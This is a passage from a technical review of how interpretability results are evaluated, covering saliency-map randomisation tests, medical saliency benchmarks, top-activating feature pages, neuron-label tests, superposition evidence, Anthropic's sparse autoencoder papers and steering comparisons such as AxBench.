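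Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of task distorted the results. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even a random network may respond to it. If it does, its saliency map will agree with the correct map for the trained network, which also highlights the digit, even if the saliency method works perfectly. Many photographs in the standard collections also show a single centred object.

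Researchers built tasks on which a trained and an untrained network should differ. In one task, each image shows two photographs side by side, each from a different group of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the photograph from the espresso's group determines the label. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Its guided backpropagation map highlights only the espresso, while an untrained network's map highlights both photographs. In another task, images contain a digit and sometimes an added shape, and the maps highlight whichever of the two the network learned to identify.

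The paper's evidence consists of example images. These are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, but they can't establish how often it does on the tasks people care about.

Binder and colleagues found a different problem, in the scoring. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch (how far their values rise and fall together), σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. For two unrelated maps the covariance is zero, so the factor is close to zero, which the test reads as a large and desirable change. A method that ignored the model and printed fresh noise every time would therefore get an excellent score. Since gradient maps are noisy anyway, part of their good result may be due to the noise.

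Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map shouldn't change completely when a network's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer on top of them can make the lake matter. When they randomised one layer of a network with connections that skip over that layer, its scores for 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The network still worked much as before, so an accurate map would have changed little.

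The result hardest to reconcile with the 2018 verdict comes from a test of what the maps highlight. The test blurred the 30 regions of each image that each method ranked most important and recorded how far the classifier's score fell. Across 1,000 images, blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation lowered the score considerably more than blurring those chosen by plain gradients or integrated gradients. This may be because guided backpropagation finds an object's prominent edges, and blurring those would lower almost any classifier's score. The test did not include an edge detector, which would have been a useful comparison.

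Given these objections, researchers can no longer claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model in general, or rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomising has any effect. But it remains true, and matters in practice, that on ordinary images a person looking at certain attractive maps could not tell a trained network from a random one. The critics do not defend using a map that doesn't depend on the model, and Yona and Greenfeld explicitly agree that a map should depend on it.

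### Explanations that nobody tested

Researchers can draw poorly supported explanations from a saliency map even when the map itself is sound. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain programs that learn to play Atari video games. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them that relied on saliency maps as evidence.

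In all 46 claims, researchers took the bright regions to be what the program was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with any additional evidence. For one, this was more saliency maps from further runs of the game, and for the other two, somebody had tested the claim by changing the program's input. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as one that a program had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

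Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using software that let them alter the game itself.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Programs often open a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map can light up at the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested the natural explanation, that the program has learned to aim at tunnels, by moving the tunnel. If the explanation were right, the bright patch should have followed the tunnel. Instead, its brightness depended heavily on where on the screen the tunnel was. The patch grew fainter when they shifted the bricks one way and brighter when they shifted them the other way. Reflecting the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't preserve the patch either.

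Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character, which suggested that the program was using the score as a guide. To test this, the experimenters reset the displayed score to zero every so often, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Play deteriorated to different degrees, so the display evidently affected the program, but the map's brightness over the score stayed close to its normal course throughout. Across the interventions, the correlation between the change in performance and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The map correctly indicated that the score mattered, but it gave almost no information about how the score affected play.

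The third explanation was that the Amidar program watches for nearby enemies, since enemies seemed to light up on the saliency maps as they approached. This pattern mostly disappeared when measured over 1,000 frames. Distance and brightness had a statistically significant relation for only two of the five enemies, and it was weak and ran in opposite directions. When the experimenters deliberately moved the enemies, they found no relation.

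Atrey and colleagues picked these three cases by watching games and noting behaviour that was atypical, interesting or popular, and they used only one kind of program. Their three failures out of three therefore can't be treated as a general failure rate. The survey is better evidence about the field because it counts untested claims out of a known total, but it doesn't count how many frames each team looked at before choosing the one it printed.

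Leavitt and Morcos discuss the wider problem in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They write that arguing from a displayed example assumes both that the method faithfully represents the model and that the example faithfully represents the phenomenon. Researchers often check neither assumption. Leavitt and Morcos compare suggestive pictures to a Rorschach test because researchers see in them what they already believed. They also cite two experiments on whether saliency maps help people predict what a network will do. The maps didn't help in one and helped only slightly in the other.

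They recommend turning the impression into a prediction that could fail. The claim "Neurons that respond to curves are the foundation of how the network works" makes no definite prediction. A stronger version would be that switching off a curve neuron lowers accuracy on round objects, and that the drop is larger for more selective neurons. They also recommend showing where an example falls in the distribution and comparing it with a baseline such as an edge detector. Their advice that "one should question their 'wow'" applies well beyond saliency maps. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard to newer methods that intervene on a model's internals. It finds that these methods produce more testable hypotheses, but that a properly falsifiable claim still needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

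### Measuring whole test sets in medicine

Radiologists can outline a tumour or a collapsed lung, so researchers can score saliency maps against these outlines for every image in a test set. The outlines show where the disease is, which may differ from what the model used.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested seven saliency methods on ten findings in chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists drew their own to show how closely one expert matches another. The study used two scores, overlap and hits. Overlap is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. A hit requires only that the map's brightest point fall inside the reference outline. The choice of score matters for individual images, since one map of fluid around the lung counted as a hit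 with an overlap of just 0.078.

Grad-CAM did best overall, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% worse (15.0% to 43.2%).

The averages hide large differences between conditions. The overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. A vendor could fill a brochure with real consolidation maps and give the impression that the software outperforms doctors. Good predictions did not guarantee good maps either. The model detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the brightest point on the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

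Saporta and colleagues scored only images in which the model had correctly found the condition, which favoured the maps. They also stress that they can't tell whether a badly placed map is due to the saliency method or to a model that relied on the wrong part of the image. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested location, but also whether maps changed when the model's weights were randomised, and whether they were repeatable and reproducible. They recommend that anyone who wants a network to locate an abnormality should train it to do that rather than rely on a saliency map.

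In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested a commercial prototype on chest X-rays they had altered so subtly that experts asked to pick out the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time. The alterations lowered the prototype's score on the standard accuracy measure by 8.6% but did not affect its saliency map. A radiologist using the product could not have told from the map that the prediction had become less reliable.

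A random sample can be as revealing as a full count. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 randomly chosen Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The paper was promoting a rival method, which created an incentive to find fault with Grad-CAM, but random selection and blind rating leave much less room for bias than a hand-picked gallery would.

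### Saliency evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now have many numerical tests of saliency maps, which often give conflicting results. The usual test is deletion, in which software hides an image's pixels in order of their supposed importance and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. A low average confidence means the map highlighted pixels that the model's prediction depended on.

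*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) found that the result depends on how the patches are hidden, using a network that classifies breast MRI scans. Lower scores are better. Painting patches black in random order scored 0.355, and the saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the maps looked no better than chance. When the network was made to ignore the patches altogether, random order scored 0.512 and the methods scored between 0.336 and 0.417, clearly better than chance. Black patches probably distort the test because they create images unlike anything the network has seen. The order of the best two methods also changed with the procedure.

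Poolpol and colleagues display a malignant scan on which every method designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlights the lesion. The methods' scores over the test set differ considerably, so readers could not have ranked them by looking at this scan. The study covers one network, with 57% accuracy on 116 test scans, so its ranking may not hold for more accurate networks.

*Back to the Baseline* describes similar instability in earlier work, where the ranking of six methods changed with the value used to replace the hidden pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a checklist for reporting such results, sensibly recommends using several different measures and publishing their disagreements.

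The 2018 test is now fairly routine in some places. *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports it for a new saliency method alongside the other scores, because a map can do well on those and still be largely independent of the model. The test has also spread to papers that aren't about saliency. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) includes it along with a deletion test on 200 images and a control that ranks pixels at random.

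Practice varies among medical papers. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports Grad-CAM scores for all 912 images, with an overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines and a hit rate of 0.91, far better than the chest X-ray results. It also reports that radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with the maps. But each radiologist read the scans first without the maps and then with them, so some of the gain may come from a second look.

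*PulmoX-Net*, also from 2026, reports that 95% of 100 maps corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality. But all 100 came from images the model had classified correctly, so the figure leaves out the model's mistakes, where a doctor would most need the map to reveal something wrong. *LungCraft* makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. It displays maps that fall on tumours and concludes that "the model is always focused on radiologically meaningful areas", but those maps can show only that it sometimes is. *Efficient Deep Network Architectures for Fast Chest X-Ray Tuberculosis Screening and Visualization* handled the same problem well in 2019. It discusses "selected" maps in the text, but its supplement adds about ten random ones for each kind of outcome, including false positives and false negatives.

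### How much of this was selection

The weakness of guided backpropagation stayed hidden because researchers did not routinely compare its maps with those from a random network. Choosing flattering images had little to do with it, since a random sample of photographs would also have produced crisp outlines. Selection mattered mostly in the choice of methods. Researchers favoured methods whose pictures looked right, and a method that traces edges will look right on almost any photograph.

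The medical results are different. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test in 2018, yet its maps fit some conditions well and others badly, and a selection can make it look like either an expert or a failure. Here a random sample or a full count corrects the impression, and a random network would not. The explanations of game-playing programs needed neither remedy so much as an experiment. A fair sample of frames would have exposed the supposed link between enemies and brightness, but only moving the tunnel could test whether the program was aiming at it. Anyone assessing a newer method has to ask for all of these separately. (Researchers have since applied the random-network control to sparse autoencoders.)

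Correction was slow, although it required little and resetting a network's weights was nothing new. Guided backpropagation appeared at the end of 2014, and the randomisation tests came almost four years later, in October 2018. The main qualifications to those tests followed in 2021 and 2022. *LungCraft* made its claim about what the model "always" does in June 2026, more than seven years after the original warning against relying on visual inspection.

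## Neurons and features shown by their strongest examples

A saliency map explains a single prediction. To explain a neuron or a feature, researchers usually publish a page of its top-activating examples with a short label. They leave something out at every step of making this page, though it looks more like data than a saliency map does because it shows real text with real activations.

### Building a feature page

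To learn what one feature of a language model responds to, a researcher can run a large collection of text through the model and record the feature's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word). The collection limits what she can find. A feature that responds mainly to Swahili will look like something else if the collection contains no Swahili.

A researcher sorts passages by how strongly they activate a neuron or feature and keeps the top few. *Scaling Monosemanticity* takes its displayed examples from the 20 passages that activate each feature most strongly, though readers can click through to a larger random set. If a feature is active on 100,000 passages, a top-20 list leaves out 99,980 of them.

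Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, measured what such a list can hide. They studied a very small language model at Anthropic, and one of their features responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from the characters alone. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share is 98% where the activation is above 5, and only 25% where the feature is barely active. A page of top examples would show almost pure Arabic, although about a fifth of the tokens that activate the feature are something else. (Even 25% is nearly 200 times the base rate, so the weak activations are far from random.)

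Neurons and features often respond weakly to things related to what activates them strongly. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is weakly active on other bridges and monuments. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a Titanic neuron whose weak activations include other voyages and steam engines. But Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons that seem to have one meaning in their top examples turn out to be polysemantic at weaker activations. Ten top examples could also easily miss a rare second use, such as the "Tornado" mode of a Colorado neuron described in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

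A reader who sees the label "Arabic script" will probably assume both that the text is Arabic whenever the feature is active (specificity) and that the feature is active whenever the text is Arabic (sensitivity). Top examples provide some evidence of specificity but none of sensitivity, because a passage that fits the label but leaves the feature inactive never enters the ranking. Bricken and colleagues found such passages when they looked at random examples. The Arabic feature was inactive on five instances of "al-", the Arabic for "the", where a different feature was active. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, doubted the label of a supposed Rwanda feature because it didn't respond to the word "Rwanda" at all.

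Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that sensitivity was harder to measure than specificity, because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, the paper shows that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was strongly active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, which is reassuring, but only about that feature.

A label based on inputs also leaves out what the neuron does to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, one about who wrote a Gospel and the other about the password cracker John the Ripper. The neuron's automated label doesn't mention John.

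Finally, the researcher chooses which features to publish, and those with the clearest top examples are the natural choice. So she selects twice, first from a feature's activations and then from the features.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the choice of text collection alone can change what a neuron appears to mean. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, with its learned values intact, unlike the BERT in the dead-salmon experiment. Two collections came from Wikipedia, one from the question site Quora and one from online novels. BERT's final layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron.

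The top examples for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three datasets, and any one of the three lists would have made a convincing feature page. In the Quora dataset, they were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In one of the Wikipedia collections, they were historical sentences that began with a date, including one about an RAF pilot who rammed a German bomber. In the novels, they were descriptions of people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

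The researchers picked neurons at random to find out how common this was. For comparison, they added random directions (arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers) and sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random.

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
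|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Most of these patterns were real, since the annotators found far fewer in random sentences. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's top examples is poor evidence that the model uses that neuron for anything in particular. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

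The explanation is mostly geometric. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and therefore alike. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so a different group of neighbours is farthest out in each. Similarly, people in Italy's northernmost towns mostly speak German and Norway's northernmost towns are Arctic ports, but "north" means neither "German-speaking" nor "Arctic port".

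Unusual sentences made the problem worse. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest supplied 48% of all top examples, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the outliers. The annotators also differed in how many patterns they found, with one finding 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

Some neurons did have a stable meaning. For about a quarter of neuron–word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the neuron's range within a single collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce.

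The annotated sample was small and came from the last layer of one model, so the percentages may not apply to newer models or to features. Other kinds of neuron may also be less vulnerable to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one specific next word should behave more consistently, and reports that their top examples came from at least two parts of a mixed collection, though it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur. Repeating the ranking on a second collection is an easy precaution, but readers can't tell from a feature page built from a single collection whether anyone took it.

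### Testing labels on new text

In 2023, OpenAI researchers published labels written by GPT-4 for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each label by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it and correlating the predictions with the real values. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 labels drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

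For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each in a sentence. They also searched a large collection for text that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the label. This gives two rates:

precision = fitting inputs that activate the neuron / all fitting inputs = 0.64

recall = fitting inputs that activate the neuron / all inputs that activate it = 0.50

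The neuron was inactive on 36% of the inputs that should have activated it, and half of the inputs that did activate it were unrelated to the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not Thursday, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, labelled as responding to colour words, responded to violet but not magenta. The labels contain some information, since their F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. But F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score, so within this top group a higher OpenAI score did not indicate a better label.

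The way OpenAI chose its test passages explains much of this. Each score used ten passages, of which five contained top activations and five were random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but the test will reveal this only if one of the random passages happens to contain "2001". If 1 passage in 1,000 does, the probability is

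1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

and the label will get a perfect score 99.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues found the errors because they deliberately looked for inputs that fit the label.

Their test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero, however weak, so some of the apparent errors may have little effect on the model. They also tested effects directly by copying activations from one prompt into another. For example, the model correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a group of neurons represents the year, copying their activations from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001.

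On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons labelled as numerical did somewhat better than random, but far worse than neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect. They see the labels as useful for suggesting hypotheses, which seems fair, but the labels would have been little help to a customer deciding which part of GPT-2 XL to edit.

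### The car feature and the dog neurons

Researchers have usually used the superposition hypothesis to explain why single neurons are hard to label. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

Two neurons, for instance, can hold three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

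If only B is present, the neurons' activity is (−0.5, 0.87). A later layer can check for each feature by multiplying this activity by the feature's direction, number by number, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero. It gets 1 for B and 0 for A and C, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the layer gets only 0.5 for each. The scheme therefore works well as long as features seldom occur together. However, the first neuron takes part in all three features, so it looks polysemantic. If real networks work this way, researchers can't identify the features by studying neurons one at a time, and they need a tool such as the SAE to separate them.

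Standard evidence for superposition came from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. They traced how the network builds a car detector from detectors for wheels, windows and bodywork. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread across a set of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons, where later layers could retrieve it.

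Writers cited the example for years. A 2020 newsletter summary, Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, listed the "car + dog superposition neurons" among the paper's "substantive evidence". Another InceptionV1 neuron, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, became at least as well known. *Towards Monosemanticity* mentions it in its opening paragraphs, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* described it for a general audience.

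In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, withdrew the interpretation of the car circuit. He wrote that it was the only circuit of its kind in the paper and "the only one I ever saw". The interpretation implied that later neurons would retrieve the car from the dog neurons, but according to Cammarata no neuron uses that combination. He now thinks the circuit shows ordinary generalisation and composition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he also now believes that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars.

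The cat-and-car neuron would have been weak evidence for superposition in any case, because a neuron might become polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, A to D, each of which requires a different answer. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right but must guess among three answers for the other inputs. Its average loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two answers, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, although nothing is in superposition.

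One sound circuit would have been enough to show that such circuits exist. The car circuit was poor evidence about networks in general, because nobody had counted similar circuits. If Cammarata is right, it didn't show even that such circuits exist, because the only example had been misinterpreted.

His withdrawal removes one piece of evidence for superposition but doesn't refute it. Anthropic researchers had also shown that superposition can arise in small artificial networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to early layers of the same classifier, found curve detectors that weren't apparent in individual neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. Cammarata's strongest counter-evidence is his finding that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easily interpretable after ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's design. But he calls the essay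 a working hypothesis, and Stanford's Christopher Potts, a co-author of the GPT-2 XL tests, reportedly considers it little more than a hunch. The essay's estimate that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main function (counting positive and negative activations separately) needs separate evidence.

### Showcase features and random samples at Anthropic

Anthropic's two main SAE papers show how a team can publish selected features and also report on typical ones.

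*Towards Monosemanticity* decomposes a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features and examines four in detail. These respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters). Bricken and colleagues describe the four as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", because a program can recognise each kind of text. Even so, the correlation between a feature's activity and the program's output was 0.8 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The researchers attribute the base64 figure mostly to an overly broad program.

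They then asked how interpretable the other features were. They set aside 460 features (11%) that were never or almost never active. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored 412 activation ranges from a sample of 162 features and neurons, without being told which was which. The team drew his examples evenly from the whole range of activation because it thought its earlier work had relied too heavily on top examples. The median score, out of 14, was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't form any hypothesis. Examples with stronger activations fit their labels better.

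A larger automated test supported the same conclusion. The team gave Claude the label of a feature or neuron and asked whether it would promote a particular token. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also links to a browser of all the features, which readers can sort at random.

However, the model was tiny, and the human scores come from a single rater with a stake in the result. The rater could perhaps have guessed which sets came from neurons because they looked messier.

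*Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Its first four examples are features that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The researchers chose them because they were straightforward to interpret, and state that they aren't representative. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each, and the strong ones all matched the label closely. To show that the SAE hadn't just rediscovered neurons, the team also checked a random subset of features. For 82% of them, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

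The figure of over 30 million features that Amodei and others quote comes from the largest SAE. About 65% of those features were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million. (A few of the dead features may respond to things too rare to appear in the sample.) The proportion of dead features was 35% for the middle SAE and 2% for the smallest. The paper reports all this plainly, but the quoted figure includes the dead features.

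The paper also has a good test for missing features, which starts from lists made independently of the method. Claude could name every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. A reader browsing only the existing features would not notice the gap.

### Casper's predictions and the replies

On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, then scored it. He praised its "brilliant experiments" but objected that, like much earlier work, it relied on "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". (A streetlight demo is one that looks only where success is easy, like the man who searches for his keys under the lamp.)

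The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists Casper's ten predictions. By his count, the first three came true and the other seven didn't. The first, which he gave a 99% chance, was that people would look at the inputs that activate features and judge whether they made sense. The third was a proof of concept for a useful kind of task. The sixth, which failed, was that Anthropic would find and remove a harmful behaviour at least about as well as existing methods could.

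The paper scored −0.74 under Casper's rule, which awards 1 − *p* for each thing it did and −*p* for each thing it didn't, where *p* is the probability he had given. Summed over all ten, this comes to

score = (number achieved) − (sum of the probabilities) = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper had therefore expected between three and four successes and counted three. One more would have made the score positive, so the result was only slightly disappointing. The pattern of results is more informative than the score, because Casper had given every success a probability above 50% and every failure a probability below 50%. He correctly predicted that Anthropic would show examples without comparing its method with others. The market was on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by late May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet, and it resolved to no.

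Casper's charge of cherry-picking is only partly fair, because he overlooks the random samples, which support a claim about typical features. His complaint about usefulness is stronger, because even a fair sample of features can't show that an SAE does a job better than a tool that needs fewer resources. He also criticised the paper for not citing Bolukbasi and colleagues, who described an illusion he thought the paper's method was prone to. Random samples from the same collection as the top examples wouldn't rule out that illusion. For the showcase features, there is some evidence against it, since they also respond to relevant images although the SAE was trained only on text.

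Several commenters defended Anthropic. Casper had linked its publicity to a claim by the investment firm a16z, in a letter to the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic had never said this, and that its researcher Chris Olah had told the New York Times the same day that many challenges remained. Another thought a16z was lying. Casper mostly accepted this, but suggested that unqualified statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contribute to the misconception. That sentence doesn't specify how many features are interpretable, so readers can easily mistake a claim about some features for a claim about features in general.

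Other replies concerned the paper's purpose. One commenter argued that it mattered whether SAEs work on large models, and that independent researchers couldn't have run that experiment. Another asked whether steering counted as a practical task. Casper answered that he had marked the third prediction as a success for that reason, but that the team had chosen which changes to make and hadn't compared steering with other ways of editing a model. He would have preferred a list of edits fixed in advance. He acknowledged that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE must first be trained, which takes a lot of computing power.

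The most specific criticism came from a commenter who agreed with him and had browsed the feature for dangerous AI. To serve as an alarm, the feature should activate more strongly as text becomes more relevant, with a smooth increase. But some of its weakest activations were on highly relevant passages, such as one about machines programmed to "Destroy all technology other than their own". The commenter admitted cherry-picking this example, but feared that the feature would miss other relevant text entirely, and concluded that the only reasonable threshold was zero. At that threshold, even the Arabic feature, one of Anthropic's clearest, would give a false alarm on about one in five flagged tokens.

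## Steering demonstrations and selected circuits

Top-activating examples show what a feature responds to. Researchers test what the feature does by changing its activation and observing the model's output. This is stronger evidence, but readers still see mostly the cases that worked.

### Golden Gate Claude

Steering in its simplest form adds α*d*, a scaled copy of a feature's direction, to the model's activity *x*. *Scaling Monosemanticity* uses a variant called clamping, in which an engineer chooses the value *c* that the feature should have. If its present value is *f*, the software computes

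*x*(new) = *x* + (*c* − *f*)*d*

Suppose the engineer has set *c* to 10 and a user asks for a pasta recipe, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature is at 0. The software adds 10*d* to *x* at every token, and the model's later layers use the result. The rest of *x* and the model's weights don't change.

In May 2024 Anthropic turned this feature up in Claude 3 Sonnet and let the public talk to the modified model for a limited time. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that he asked it to name a pet pelican and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

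The demonstration is good evidence that the direction affects the output, because a random direction would be very unlikely to make a model talk about one particular bridge. Visitors also typed their own questions, so Anthropic selected the feature but not the prompts.

The demonstration is much weaker evidence that "Golden Gate Bridge" is a complete label. The same direction might also promote other landmarks, and a visitor who kept hearing about the bridge would probably not notice. The demonstration also didn't measure side effects, such as whether the pasta recipe still worked, or compare steering with prompting. An instruction to mention the bridge in every answer might have produced much the same conversations without training an SAE.

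Anthropic itself addressed some of these issues five months later in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which describes the earlier steering experiments as "qualitative" and tests steering as a way to reduce social bias.

### Steering against prompts and simple baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting on a large scale in *AxBench*. They used Gemma 2, a family of open Google models for which Google had also published SAEs. They sampled 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features for each of four layers, two in a model with 2 billion parameters and two in one with 9 billion. They tested each method on two tasks.

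In the detection task, the method had to tell whether a text contained the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts, including deliberately confusing ones that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and read fluently (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

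score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a single zero makes the score zero. A fluent essay about the bridge therefore scores zero if the user wanted a recipe. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions and tested it on five others.

The simplest alternative to an SAE was the difference in means, which subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it and uses the result as the direction *d*. The table gives average scores for the main methods. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept is rated higher than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

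| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning of the model's activity) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning of the weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
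| SAE feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe (a simple trained classifier) | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

SAEs did badly on both tasks. In direct comparisons on the same concept, prompting beat the SAE 94.5% of the time and difference-in-means beat it 58.7% of the time.

Poor labels explain much of the detection result. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated their training texts, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. The gap between detection and steering was even clearer for the linear probe, which was one of the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. A vendor who demonstrates that a direction detects a concept therefore hasn't shown that the direction can control it.

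Counting words scored 0.914 on the detection task, so the task was also fairly easy. As steering strength increased, every method made the model worse at following the user's instruction. A demonstration at one well-chosen strength won't show this decline.

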